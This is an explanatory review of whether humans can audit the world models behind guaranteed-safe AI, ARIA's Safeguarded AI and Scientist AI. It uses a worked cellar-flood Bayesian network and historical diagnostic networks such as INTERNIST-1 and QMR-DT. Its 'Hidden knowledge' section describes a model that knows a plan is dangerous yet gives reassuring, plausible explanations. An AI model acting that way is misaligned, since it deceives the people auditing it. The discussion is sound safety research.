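# Large human-checked probabilistic models as evidence about the world models proposed for AI safety

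## The question and the concepts it needs

In AI safety, a world model is a mathematical description of how a system's actions affect its surroundings, used to predict consequences. Can people check a world model that is broad enough to support a safety guarantee? Two proposals depend on the answer. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out guaranteed-safe AI, in which a proof or a numerical bound shows that an AI system keeps to acceptable outcomes. The guarantee holds only relative to the world model, so a mistake in the model carries over to the guarantee. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes Scientist AI, a system that estimates how probable statements are and has no goals of its own. The paper bases its case for the system's safety partly on people being able to examine its answers step by step.

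Some evidence already exists, because people have been building large probabilistic models for decades, for example to diagnose diseases or estimate how often a nuclear plant will have an accident. Many of these models are explicit, meaning that their builders wrote down the variables, links and probabilities and stated what each one means. A person can look up any entry, though that doesn't mean anyone has read them all.

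### A network with three variables

The most common form of explicit probabilistic model is the Bayesian network, a graph of variables joined by arrows that may not form a loop. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the values of its direct causes, called its parents.

A simple example models one week in a house where an electric pump keeps the cellar dry. The model has three yes-or-no variables: heavy rain, pump failure and flood. Arrows run from heavy rain and from pump failure to flood. Six probabilities, invented for this example, complete the model.

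| Probability of | Value |
|---|---|
| heavy rain | 0.10 |
| pump failure | 0.05 |
| flood, given heavy rain and pump failure | 0.80 |
| flood, given heavy rain and a working pump | 0.02 |
| flood, given no heavy rain and pump failure | 0.01 |
| flood, given no heavy rain and a working pump | 0.001 |

How likely is a flood in a given week? Rain and pump failure can combine in four ways, and each contributes the probability of the combination times the probability of a flood given that combination:

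- rain, pump fails: 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.004
- rain, pump works: 0.10 × 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0019
- no rain, pump fails: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00045
- no rain, pump works: 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.000855

The sum is about 0.0072, or one week in 139. The owner can also use these figures to reason from effect to cause. If he or she finds the cellar flooded, the probability that the pump has failed is (0.004 + 0.00045) / 0.0072, or about 62%.

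An auditor of this model would first check how the variables are defined, including how much rain counts as heavy and whether a pump running at half power counts as failed. Such definitions are easy to get wrong. In the textbook chapter *Knowledge Engineering with Bayesian Networks*, Korb and Nicholson give the example of a variable for a patient's disease with the values lung cancer, bronchitis and tuberculosis. These values don't cover a patient who has a different disease or two of the three. The auditor would then check the arrows, such as whether rain affects flooding and in that direction, and compare the six numbers with weather records and the pump's service history.

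The remaining problem, and the hard one, is what the builder left out. The pump is electric, and storms cut the electricity. Suppose the pump fails in 5% of weeks, as in the table, but three in five of those failures happen in weeks of heavy rain. All six numbers are still correct, but the true probability of a flood is about 0.026, or one week in 38, which is nearly four times the model's answer. The model is wrong because it has no arrow from rain to pump failure.

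Adding that arrow raises the count from six numbers to seven, because the pump now needs one failure probability for wet weeks and another for dry ones. A full table with no network would also need seven, because three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations whose probabilities must sum to one. The original network therefore needed fewer numbers only because it left out that arrow. Missing arrows reduce the count much more in larger networks. *Building Bayesian Network Models in Medicine* (Mani, Valtorta and McDermott, 2005) gives a five-variable example in which a full table needs 191 independent numbers and the network needs 31. The network needs 160 fewer because it claims that certain variables have no direct bearing on one another, and an auditor has to judge those claims as well as the remaining numbers.

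Barbaros Yet and colleagues write in *A framework to present Bayesian networks to domain experts and potential users* that the knowledge and assumptions behind most Bayesian networks are often clear only to their developers. They propose that developers also record the relevant factors they decided to exclude, so that experts without technical training can criticise those exclusions.

### Building, testing and auditing

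The literature often fails to distinguish between building, testing and auditing a model like this. Building it means choosing the variables, arrows and numbers, using expert judgement, data or both. Testing it means running it on cases and comparing its outputs with what happened or with what an expert would have concluded. Auditing it means examining its contents and assumptions directly, whatever its outputs.

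*Network Engineering for Complex Belief Networks* (Mahoney and Laskey, 1996) distinguishes the last two. It describes a set of networks for military intelligence, which estimated from observations what kind of unit was at a location and how long it would stay. In elicitation review, experts went over a module's definitions, independence assumptions and probabilities. In case-based evaluation, the experts wrote scenarios and looked at the resulting probabilities. Mahoney and Laskey could cover a high proportion of the possible cases only in small scenarios, because even twenty yes-or-no observations allow more than a million combinations.

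A model can perform passably on cases even though its contents are absurd. Mani and colleagues built MENTOR, a network of 23 variables that estimates a child's risk of intellectual disability from facts about the parents, the pregnancy and the birth. They first used an algorithm to learn networks from a long-running study of mothers and children. A specialist then checked the arrows against three rules: a later event cannot cause an earlier one, and an arrow may not contradict common sense or established medical knowledge. One learned network had nine arrows that broke a rule, including one that made a child's health problems a cause of the child's sex, and another network had fourteen.

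The network with nine bad arrows still gave affected children a higher mean risk than the others, 18% compared with 16%, a small but statistically significant difference. The network with fourteen bad arrows showed no significant difference. After the specialist removed and added arrows and revised the probabilities for the child's test score, the means were 21% and 16%. On a separate set of more than 16,000 children, the corrected network averaged 25% for affected children and 18% for the rest. The audit therefore probably improved the predictions here, but only modestly. Mani and colleagues suspected that many relevant causes were missing because nobody had measured them. They do not document an item-by-item review of all the probabilities.

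The gap between testing and auditing matters more for safety than for average accuracy, because the cases of most concern are rare or have never occurred, so tests hardly cover them. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a world model is safe. In *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (2013), which covers networks built from expert opinion, Pitchforth and Mengersen similarly define a valid model as one that describes both a system's output and the mechanism that produces it. They want reviewers to check the structure, the division of variables into states, and the numbers separately before testing the behaviour of the whole network.

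The terms are easy to confuse, because "validation" can mean either activity and "audit" has a looser sense in AI governance. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, found that recent audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on querying the system and observing its outputs, which is testing in the terms used here. The OCC (2026), which regulates US national banks, announced guidance on financial models that distinguishes more carefully between developing a model, validating its conceptual soundness and analyzing its outcomes. The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

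It also matters who does the auditing. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts, which small projects seldom manage. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (2026) describes a network meant to help robots sort casualties by urgency. Engineers interviewed three emergency-medicine experts, turned their statements into a draft with probabilities, and took the draft back to the same three experts, who looked for gaps and challenged assumptions. This was a real audit of the network's contents, but the experts were checking a version of their own opinions. Pitchforth and Mengersen observe that experts very rarely disagree with their own judgement, and they recommend having one group of experts build the model and another review it.

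Software has not helped much either. *BARD* (2020), which presents a tool for building networks in groups, notes that the standard packages supported validation against data but gave experts no structured way to review a model, only ad hoc "what if" trials.

### Full and local audits

A full audit covers every variable, link, number and assumption in a model, while a local audit covers only the parts used for one answer. Both ideas appear in the safety proposals. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one grade of world model as "fully audited by human domain experts". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the newer design for Scientist AI, which can return an answer along with the intermediate statements that support it, and a local auditor could read those statements.

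A full audit does not require any one person to understand the whole model. In Mahoney and Laskey's experience, a network with hundreds or thousands of variables is too complex for anyone to comprehend at once, so they divided theirs into modules that experts could think about separately. A team could in principle audit every module separately, but somebody would still have to check that the modules are as independent as the division assumes.

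Local audits take much less work, but they can miss a dependency that the network leaves out. In the cellar example, the original network has no arrow between heavy rain and pump failure, so its estimate of how likely the pump is to fail in a week of heavy rain depends only on the pump's failure probability of 0.05. An auditor who checks only that number against the service history will find it correct and pass it. But the true probability in a week of heavy rain is 0.30, because the failures cluster in wet weeks. A useful local audit must therefore also examine the assumption that nothing outside the selected part affects the answer, and judging that assumption can take a lot of knowledge.

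### Scope and checkability

Two tests follow from all this, and each historical model has to face both.

The first is adequate scope, which means that the model includes everything that could materially change the answer to the safety question. Whether the scope is adequate therefore depends on the question. The cellar model fails as an estimate of flood risk, but an owner can rely on it to decide whether to look at the pump first after a flood, because the answer is yes at both 62% and the corrected figure of 91%. The Federal Reserve makes the general point for banks that even a sound and accurate model can carry high risk if someone misapplies it.

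To judge whether a model's scope is adequate, an auditor has to compare the model with something outside it. Pitchforth and Mengersen, who had modelled how long arriving passengers take to get through Australian airports, suggest comparing the variables with the research literature and with the factors that regulating bodies consider important. This works where such sources exist, but it is hard to see what the auditor would compare the model with for hazards that nobody has yet described.

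The second test is human checkability. A model passes if people with the right knowledge can complete the audit that the guarantee needs in the time they have, and would catch the errors large enough to change the answer. The model's contents must be written down for this to be possible, but that does not show that anyone could finish the audit.

The two tests conflict. Korb and Nicholson explain that model builders have fewer numbers to obtain if they use fewer variables, arrows and states, but sometimes need more of all three to represent the subject faithfully. They add that excess detail can also reduce accuracy. Still, a safety question about an AI system that acts widely in the world would seem to strongly favour a more detailed model.

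### Measures of size

Comparing models requires some idea of their size, but the usual measures of size give very different results. The figures below come from bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a collection of benchmark networks. A parameter is one number that someone must set before the model can compute answers.

| Network | Subject | Variables | Links | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
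| ANDES | tutoring students in physics | 223 | 338 | 1,157 |
| MILDEW | fungicide use on wheat | 35 | 46 | 540,150 |
| MUNIN | diagnosis of nerve and muscle disorders | 1,041 | 1,397 | 80,592 |

MUNIN has thirty times as many variables as MILDEW but less than a sixth as many parameters. The number of parameters depends on the size of the probability tables behind the variables, which grow with the number of arrows pointing to each variable and the number of states each variable has. Counts of variables and links don't show how large these tables are. An effect with two yes-or-no causes needs four numbers, one with ten causes needs 1,024, and one with twenty needs more than a million, unless the builder uses a shortcut that reduces the count. Adding states also enlarges the tables quickly. In an example from Mani and colleagues, a four-state variable with five two-state parents has a table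 with 128 entries, and adding the category "missing" to all six variables increases this to 1,215.

The number of parameters comes closest to measuring how much an auditor would have to read, but it too can mislead. A short formula may generate half a million parameters, in which case it makes more sense to audit the formula. The count also doesn't distinguish a parameter that decides the answer from one that hardly affects it.

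Simulators are programs, not tables, so their size is usually measured in lines of code. This measure leaves out the data files and external software that a program depends on, and it counts a line that prints a heading the same as a line that sets how fast a disease spreads.

Person-hours measure effort directly. At one minute per parameter, reading ANDES would take about 19 hours and reading MILDEW about 9,000, or four and a half years of full-time work. But published hours often combine building and reviewing, and they do not measure what share of the errors reviewers caught. None of these measures captures scope. MILDEW, for example, has more than half a million parameters but covers one disease of one crop.

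## What the two safety proposals require of a world model

MILDEW can leave out almost everything about the world because its subject is so narrow. Guaranteed-safe AI and Scientist AI would use their world models to answer much broader questions. In one version of guaranteed-safe AI, experts audit the whole model. Scientist AI's model, as its designers now describe it, is too large to list, so people would read the reasons behind individual answers instead.

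### The components of guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues combine the world model with a safety specification and a verifier. The specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier proves or bounds how well the AI system meets that specification, relative to the world model.

Suppose an AI system runs the pump in the cellar example. Its world model is the original network of three variables, and its safety specification allows at most a 1% probability of a flood in any week. The verifier computes a probability of 0.72%, so the system passes. But the network lacks the arrow from rain to pump failure, and the true probability is about 2.6%. The guarantee is therefore false, even though the verifier calculated correctly and the specification matches what the owner wants.

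Without a world model, a developer cannot guarantee outcomes. A verifier could still check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that the controller always switches the pump on when a sensor detects water. But verifying that the cellar then stays dry would require a model of the world.

In the formal version, the safety check takes account of the real world only through a world model m. The model takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. It returns a set because the builders may be unable to justify any single distribution. A policy π is the rule by which the system chooses actions, given what it has observed and done so far. The specification ψ assigns a number ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system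 qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range.

For that reason, the definition requires adequate scope. The world model should cover all possible future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should also be conservative, allowing more possible behaviours than will occur. It need not model the whole world, and not all of its predictions need to be precise. Dalrymple and colleagues let the level of detail depend on the specification and on where the system operates.

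The specification therefore largely determines how detailed the world model must be. If a chatbot must never give harmful advice, the world model would have to be very detailed, because whether advice does harm can depend on many kinds of facts about the person who follows it and what happens next. A developer might instead require that the chatbot never give advice that it "believes" to be harmful. That would allow a smaller world model but require a reliable way to find out what the chatbot believes, and none exists for black-box systems. Scientist AI has the same difficulty.

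### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The second column below paraphrases their definitions, and the third lists what each definition would require people to check.

| Level | World model | What people would check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the system's design | There is no model to check |
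| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Its outputs |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models that people have made |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models, possibly machine-generated | The whole model |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws, the conditions under which they hold, and the proof |
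| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The specification |

A probabilistic causal model is a network like the cellar's in which each arrow points from a cause to its effect, so it can also predict the effects of an intervention, such as replacing the pump. A sound abstraction is a simplified model that still covers everything the underlying physics could produce.

Only the definition of Level 3 requires human experts to audit the model, and they must audit all of it. The Level 2 check is a test in the sense used so far. People check whether the generator gives weight to known scientific models, but they do not read the other models it might generate.

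Level 4 could replace only some expert judgement with physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physical dynamics would be insufficient for safety. For instance, whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone. Researchers have to infer those facts from data, and somebody has to judge whether the inference is sound.

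The paper places world models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, which is puzzling given its own definitions. Level 5 has no world model, so a hand-made one cannot belong there. Level 4 requires a formal proof connecting the model to physical laws, and the paper's examples of hand-made models include epidemic simulators, which normally have no such proof. A hand-made causal model therefore belongs at Level 3 if experts have audited all of it, and otherwise has no obvious place on the scale. So the historical models are evidence mainly about Level 3.

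Dalrymple and colleagues think the manual approach gives people the best understanding of a model's assumptions and where it applies. Engineers have used it for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or can control the operating environment. But Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a fully manual model may not be accurate enough for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. Machine learning or another automatic method would then have to produce the model. For example, language models could write it as a program, and its level would depend partly on how thoroughly people audited it.

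Human behaviour is even harder to model. The paper calls it "dubious" to assume that anyone can build a model of it that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. There may therefore be a basic trade-off between interpretability and accuracy. The paper proposes using a conservative model, which gives a range of things each person might do, and the specification must hold for all of them.

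Developers could also mix levels within one system, with rigorous models of its sensors and weaker ones of its social surroundings. That seems sensible, but wherever people affect the outcome, as they do for many of the most serious risks, the guarantee would be only as good as the weaker models.

### What the examples would have to cover

The eight applications that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch vary widely in scope. For translating a program from one programming language to another, the world model needs only the constraints on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can and cannot do, all of which an expert could plausibly read. Four of the other applications require much larger world models.

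In the self-driving car example, the world model is a set of scenarios. Each scenario includes models of the car's other components, nearby people and objects and how they behave, the road, the weather, the time of day, and human preferences. Experts would write some of these models and others would be learned from data, making the whole a hybrid model. To limit scope, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold while the car drives. If they don't, a backup system takes over with fewer assumptions and fewer rules to follow.

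Medical diagnosis has no such limit. The specification requires precise diagnoses, insight into underlying causes and effective treatment. The world model represents the human body and the environmental factors that contribute to disease. Even MUNIN, with over a thousand variables, covers only disorders of nerves and muscles.

The screening of DNA orders has a narrow and a broad form, and the difference between them comes almost entirely from the specification. The narrow form is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The paper lists this among tasks that need no complex specification or world model. The broad form is an AI system that must reject any sequence that someone could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances. Its world model has to describe how molecular structure relates to disease in general, including for molecules that nobody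 has made yet.

The last and broadest example is an AI system that designs geoengineering schemes and verifies that they stabilise the climate without damaging ecosystems. The paper describes the world model only as a model of climate dynamics under various interventions, which is too narrow for the specification because it leaves out the health of ecosystems. A government considering such a scheme would presumably also want to know how it would affect harvests and how other states would react.

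Developers can make verification easier by certifying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless they verify it again. The verifier then has to predict effects less far ahead. This helps with a cellar pump, whose worst effects appear within the week, but much less where one approved action has lasting effects, as with a new pathogen or particles released into the upper atmosphere.

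Dalrymple and colleagues also want readable models for a political reason. They want AI to have the same kind of oversight as other safety-critical industries, where developers have to state the assumptions behind their probabilistic safety assessments and regulators can challenge them. Those industries' experience with large models is therefore directly relevant.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

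The largest practical test of these ideas may be Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Dalrymple worked at ARIA when the 2024 paper appeared, and Ammann, a co-author of that paper, directs the programme. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, dated May 2026, sets out version 2.0 of the programme's thesis.

In its original thesis, published in early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could bring economic benefits in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeeper" frameworks, which let a system act only once someone has verified that it is safe.

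Version 2.0 gives up much of the second aim, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers now looks less likely, and concentrates on making society more resilient. After frontier AI advanced faster than the programme had expected, ARIA also cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on fine-tuning machine-learning models. It put the money into tooling, meaning the theory, software and interfaces with which AI agents and people can write and check formal models.

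The first applications are in cybersecurity. Ammann cites an earlier US defence programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the small core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. Verification scaled poorly with the size of the system, but AI might change that. Adequate scope is also easier to achieve for software, because the question is often whether a program does what its specification requires, and most of what matters is in the code, though assumptions about hardware and attackers remain.

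Version 2.0 describes planned progress along two axes, scope and scale. Scope here means the kinds of system that people can formally model and verify, from simple discrete programs to systems that involve physical dynamics, chance and learned components. Scale means how close the verified results come to real use, from toy examples to software that people maintain, change and attack. Neither axis measures adequate scope as defined earlier. For example, a team could make a clear advance on ARIA's first axis by learning to verify systems with continuous, random dynamics, but still omit the storm that cuts the power from its model.

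The thesis is more specific about auditing. Ammann expects that as AI agents produce longer proofs, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people would need to audit those carefully. The programme is therefore funding tools that look for edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. If they work, a small human team could oversee a much larger group of AI agents. People would have to read far less than in a Level 3 audit. But a world model consists largely of assumptions about the world, so the reduction may be large for software and much smaller for an epidemic or an economy.

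Ammann treats scientific models separately, including those of climate, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy. The goal in these fields is to make models more formal and easier to audit so that they can inform important decisions, not to certify an AI system to act on its own. Because the evidence is mixed and the causes are uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness.

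The thesis does not define consistency, but presumably a consistent model has parts that do not contradict each other or the evidence fed into it. Consistency would be useful in a model that many teams assemble from many sources, but it is a much weaker property than correctness. The original cellar network is consistent and still badly underestimates the risk of a flood. The 2024 paper included verified geoengineering as a hypothetical application, whereas version 2.0 lists climate modelling among the fields where correctness may be an unattainable target.

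### Scientist AI in 2025

The two proposals share some history through Yoshua Bengio, who leads the work on Scientist AI and co-authored the 2024 paper on guaranteed-safe AI. That paper discusses one of his approaches, in which a neural network learns a distribution over theories from data. The paper places the resulting model at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes further checks.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* develops this approach into a system with two parts. The first, which the paper calls the world model, generates theories that could explain the available data. Each theory is a causal model made of logical statements, in ordinary or formal language. The second, called the inference machine, is a neural network that estimates the probability of a possible answer Y given a question X.

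A theory gains weight if it is simple and if it makes the observed data likely:

P(theory | data) ∝ P(theory) × P(data | theory)

The ideal answer is then an average over all theories, each counted according to its weight:

P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, theory) × P(theory | data)

In an invented example, two theories fit the data on a new chemical. Under the first, which has a weight of 90%, the probability of serious harm is 0.1%. Under the second, which has a weight of 10%, it is 40%. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 4.1%. The paper counts this averaging as a safety advantage, because a system that used only the leading theory would report 0.1% and might let the chemical through.

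However, the averaging makes an audit harder. Someone who checked only the leading theory in this case would have checked almost none of what produced the answer. In practice there are far too many theories to list, so the inference machine, trained on examples from the theory generator, approximates the sum.

The paper's argument that the theories would be readable starts from a preference for simple theories. A theory loses weight if it is long or if drawing predictions from it takes a lot of computing. This should favour theories that break the world into many small mechanisms, each with only a few variables. Scientists favour the same kind of theory, and they write theirs in mathematics or plain language that other people can follow.

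A related argument is that describing how the world works is much simpler than answering questions about it. The paper's example is the board game Go, whose nine rules fit on one page of code, though playing it well takes a large neural network. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point with chess. If this is right in general, people could read the description of the world without having to read the more complicated system that answers questions about it.

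The analogy is limited because the rules of Go are complete, having been invented by people, whereas no one knows all the rules that govern the effects of a new chemical. The paper also predicts that a capable system would use many approximate theories, since it could not compute the behaviour of a large molecule, let alone a cell, directly from quantum physics. Each theory holds only within some domain, so an auditor would have to check where it applies as well as what it contains. A theory may also include the numbers that specify a machine-learned predictor. The paper describes this as a last resort because such theories are not compact, but it may be needed where nobody has found a simple explanation.

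The paper acknowledges that researchers had tried the methods for generating theories only on small theories in particular fields, with neural networks much smaller than those of frontier AI. It also acknowledges that the answers would generally remain uninterpretable, much as a physicist cannot fully explain an intuitive guess about how water will flow. Instead of reading the calculation, users could ask for an explanation and then question any part of it in more depth.

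### Scientist AI in 2026

Bengio and colleagues make questions of this sort central to the newer design. It is built from a vast set of statements, each either true or false. One of their examples is "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030".

Before training, a program would sort the data into facts and communication acts. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else counts as a communication act, a record that somebody said something. If a flat-Earth society claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, the record shows only that the society made the claim, and the system has to estimate separately how likely the claim is to be true. The paper sets out what this sorting must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it.

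A neural network called the Predictor then learns to estimate the probability of one statement given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the system's initial assumptions and its data. The Predictor can answer at once or work with an Explainer, a second learned component that proposes further statements relevant to the question.

Suppose someone asks whether the cellar will flood this week. The Explainer might propose the statement "a storm cuts off the electricity this week". The Predictor might put the probability of that at 3%, the probability of a flood with a power cut at 50%, and the probability of a flood without one at 1%. With these invented figures, the probability of a flood is 0.03 × 0.50 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 2.5%. A real question would involve more statements, and the system would approximate the sum by random sampling. It could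 return the answer with an explanation trace, a list of the intermediate statements and their probabilities.

The trace allows a local audit, in which a reader might object that 3% is too low for a rural area or that the trace ignores a blocked drain. An auditor of the cellar network can also compare each number with records. The 3% in the trace comes from a neural network, so the reader can judge whether it is plausible but cannot look up how it arose. The reader could ask for a further explanation, but it would bring more statements with probabilities of the same kind. The trace also contains only what the Explainer proposed, and a quick answer comes with no trace.

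A full audit is impossible even in principle, because there are infinitely many statements to check. Bengio and colleagues note that a causal model of so many variables cannot be an explicit list of equations, so they treat it as a computer program that produces the equation for any variable on request. One such program might be short enough to read, but the posterior is spread over many of them, and the Predictor approximates the resulting probabilities without having to store any of the programs in readable form.

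People could completely audit one part of the system, the ordinary computer code around the Predictor, which the paper calls the scaffold. The scaffold decides whether to release each answer, and the paper requires explicit, audited criteria for every such decision. The most important criterion is the guardrail. The designers name a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates its probability both if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The scaffold withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability. Doubling the probability from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, and doubling it from one in a million to two in a million adds almost the same, so for rare harms the rule depends on the ratio of the two probabilities.

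The rule is easy to read, but developers would also have to check, or assume, that its total effect stays within limits when the system applies it many times. If a thousand answers each added 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and the increases added up, the probability of harm would rise from one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that answers which are acceptable one by one could combine into a larger risk. Designers also have to choose the right harmful event, which the paper describes as a very difficult question and does not resolve.

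The design requires the Predictor to approximate the posterior closely on the questions people will ask. Above all, the Predictor must not give confident answers where the posterior is uncertain. For example, it must not put the risk of harm below 1% when the posterior probability is above 2%. With enough training, such errors should become very rare on the questions people ask, although some may always remain.

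All of this measures the Predictor against the posterior, which can itself be wrong about the world. If the data contain too little about some hazard, the posterior may give it a negligible probability. A perfectly accurate Predictor would do the same, and the guardrail would let the answer through. The paper's main safety theorem does not rule this out, because it defines a dangerous Predictor by the harm expected under the posterior from using it. Bengio and colleagues state that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior accounts for the relevant hazards, so adequate scope remains an assumption. The missing arrow in the cellar network is the same kind of gap, but a person could find that one by looking at the whole graph, which nobody can do here.

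### Hidden knowledge

A local audit is also weak if the explanation does not reflect what the system has learned. Christiano, Cotra and Xu described this problem in 2021 as eliciting latent knowledge. A capable AI system might represent internally that a plan is dangerous and still output a reassuring answer with plausible reasons, so people who audited those reasons could miss the danger.

A system that only learns to continue human text learns what people would write, whether or not it is true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes Scientist AI, which would instead treat a claim's truth as one possible cause of someone writing it, and the writer's intentions as another. Users could then ask directly whether the claim is true.

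Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include a statement about whether a claim is true whenever a question involves somebody's claim. They add that the probabilities in a trace feed into the final answer, and that training adjusts the Predictor through them. If the reasons did not support the conclusion, these probabilities would be inconsistent with each other, and training would penalise the inconsistency.

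This reply covers only knowledge the system can put into words, and the paper concedes that the problem is "not fully resolved". The network might contain information that no statement expresses, or even a hidden process that gives coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety.

For that case, the paper relies on its theorem. To cause serious harm, such a process would have to misjudge risks in a coordinated way over many questions. Under the theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two quantities. The first is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the training objective about equally well. The second is the factor by which training could increase that share. In the paper's example of a mental-health chatbot, a dangerous Predictor has to make 10,000 particular errors.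 If each error had a 1% chance and all were independent, the share would be 10 to the power of −20,000. However, the theorem does not assume independence, and according to the paper, neither quantity can be computed directly in practice.

Much of the 2026 safety case thus depends on a mathematical argument about training, and it relies less on human reading than its attention to explanations might suggest. The argument concerns deception, or something that works like it, and does not cover harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Leaving a hazard out of a model is usually a mistake of that kind, and human auditors have to catch it if anyone does.

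### The requirements compared

The two proposals require different scope, human checking and accuracy from a world model. Guaranteed-safe AI appears below at Level 3, the only level defined by a full human audit.

| Proposal | Scope | What people must check | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed-safe AI, Level 3 (Dalrymple and colleagues) | Every future effect that is relevant to the safety specification | The whole world model, and whether the specification expresses what they want | Good enough for the guarantee to carry over to the real world, with the model's own uncertainty included |
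| Safeguarded AI, version 2.0 (Ammann) | Varies by application; narrowest for software, much wider for physical systems and scientific models | Specifications and the assumptions around them | Correctness relative to a formal model; possibly only consistency for scientific models |
| Scientist AI, 2025 (*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*) | Theories that cover whatever users may ask about, including possible harms | Explanations of particular answers, in more depth on request | Close to the weighted average over all plausible theories, and closer with more computing power |
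| Scientist AI, 2026 (Bengio and colleagues) | A posterior that recognises the relevant hazards, which the theorems leave open | Explanation traces for particular answers, all of the scaffold's rules, and the choice of harmful event | Close to the posterior on the questions asked in use, and very rarely confident where the posterior is not |

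## Hand-built diagnostic networks and the assumptions that kept them manageable

Most of the largest explicit models written by hand come from medical diagnosis. They are the closest historical match to a Level 3 world model, which experts must audit in full. Their builders kept them to a workable size by assuming that many variables do not affect one another.

### INTERNIST-1

Myers recalls in *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR* that by 1970 internal medicine had grown far too large for any one person to master. He had chaired the University of Pittsburgh's department of medicine for 15 years. With the computer scientist Harry Pople, he set out to build a program that could diagnose across the whole field.

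The INTERNIST-1 program has a profile for each disease, listing the symptoms, signs, test results and other findings that occur in patients who have it. Each finding in a profile has two scores. Its frequency, from 1 to 5, measures how often patients with the disease have the finding, and its evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly the finding suggests the disease. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, fever has a frequency of 4 because most patients have it, but an evoking strength of 0 because so many other illnesses cause it.

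INTERNIST-1 scores a disease by adding points for findings it explains and subtracting points for expected findings that are absent and for findings left unexplained. It settles on a diagnosis that leads its nearest rival by at least 90 points. People can read the program's contents, but it is not an explicit probabilistic model because the scores are not probabilities. After 15 person-years of work, it covered more than 500 diseases and about 3,550 findings, with some 2,600 links between diseases (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982, *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*).

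*A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) describes how medical students and doctors wrote the disease profiles. For each one, a contributor read 50 to 250 articles, usually over two to four weeks of full-time work. A finding could go into the profile only if two separate groups had reported it from their own patients. Profiles had an average of 85 findings. A seminar led by Myers then reviewed each profile, comparing it with those of similar diseases to look for gaps and conflicting numbers.

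This was a real audit and part of the procedure for every new profile. But the evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians, so Myers was partly reviewing his own judgements. Miller describes the seminars but does not report how many errors they caught.

Miller also reports a test of whether other people could reproduce the method. Experts at seven distant sites each wrote a profile of the same disease, an abscess around the kidney, from the same 109 articles. The profiles were very similar, which suggests that the project did not depend on Myers's famous memory. However, the test covered only one of more than 500 diseases, and anything the articles left out would be missing from all the profiles.

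### QMR-DT and the noisy-OR rule

Around 1990, another group converted this knowledge base into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT. QMR (Quick Medical Reference) was INTERNIST-1's successor for personal computers. The network has two layers, with arrows running from diseases to findings. It has 534 diseases, 4,040 other nodes (evidently the findings) and 40,740 links, according to *Towards Large Diagnostic Bayesian Network Models* (van Zadelhoff, 2013). The average finding therefore has about ten possible causes.

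A full table for ten yes-or-no causes would need 1,024 numbers, but QMR-DT needs only 11, because its builders used a rule called noisy-OR.

The rule starts from what each disease does by itself. Let pᵢ be the probability that disease i, if the patient has it, is enough to produce the finding. Let p₀, the leak, be the probability that something outside the model produces it. Noisy-OR assumes that each of these possible causes succeeds or fails independently of the others. The finding is then absent only if every disease the patient has fails to produce it and the leak fails too. Independent probabilities multiply, so

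P(finding absent) = (1 − p₀) × ∏ (1 − pᵢ)

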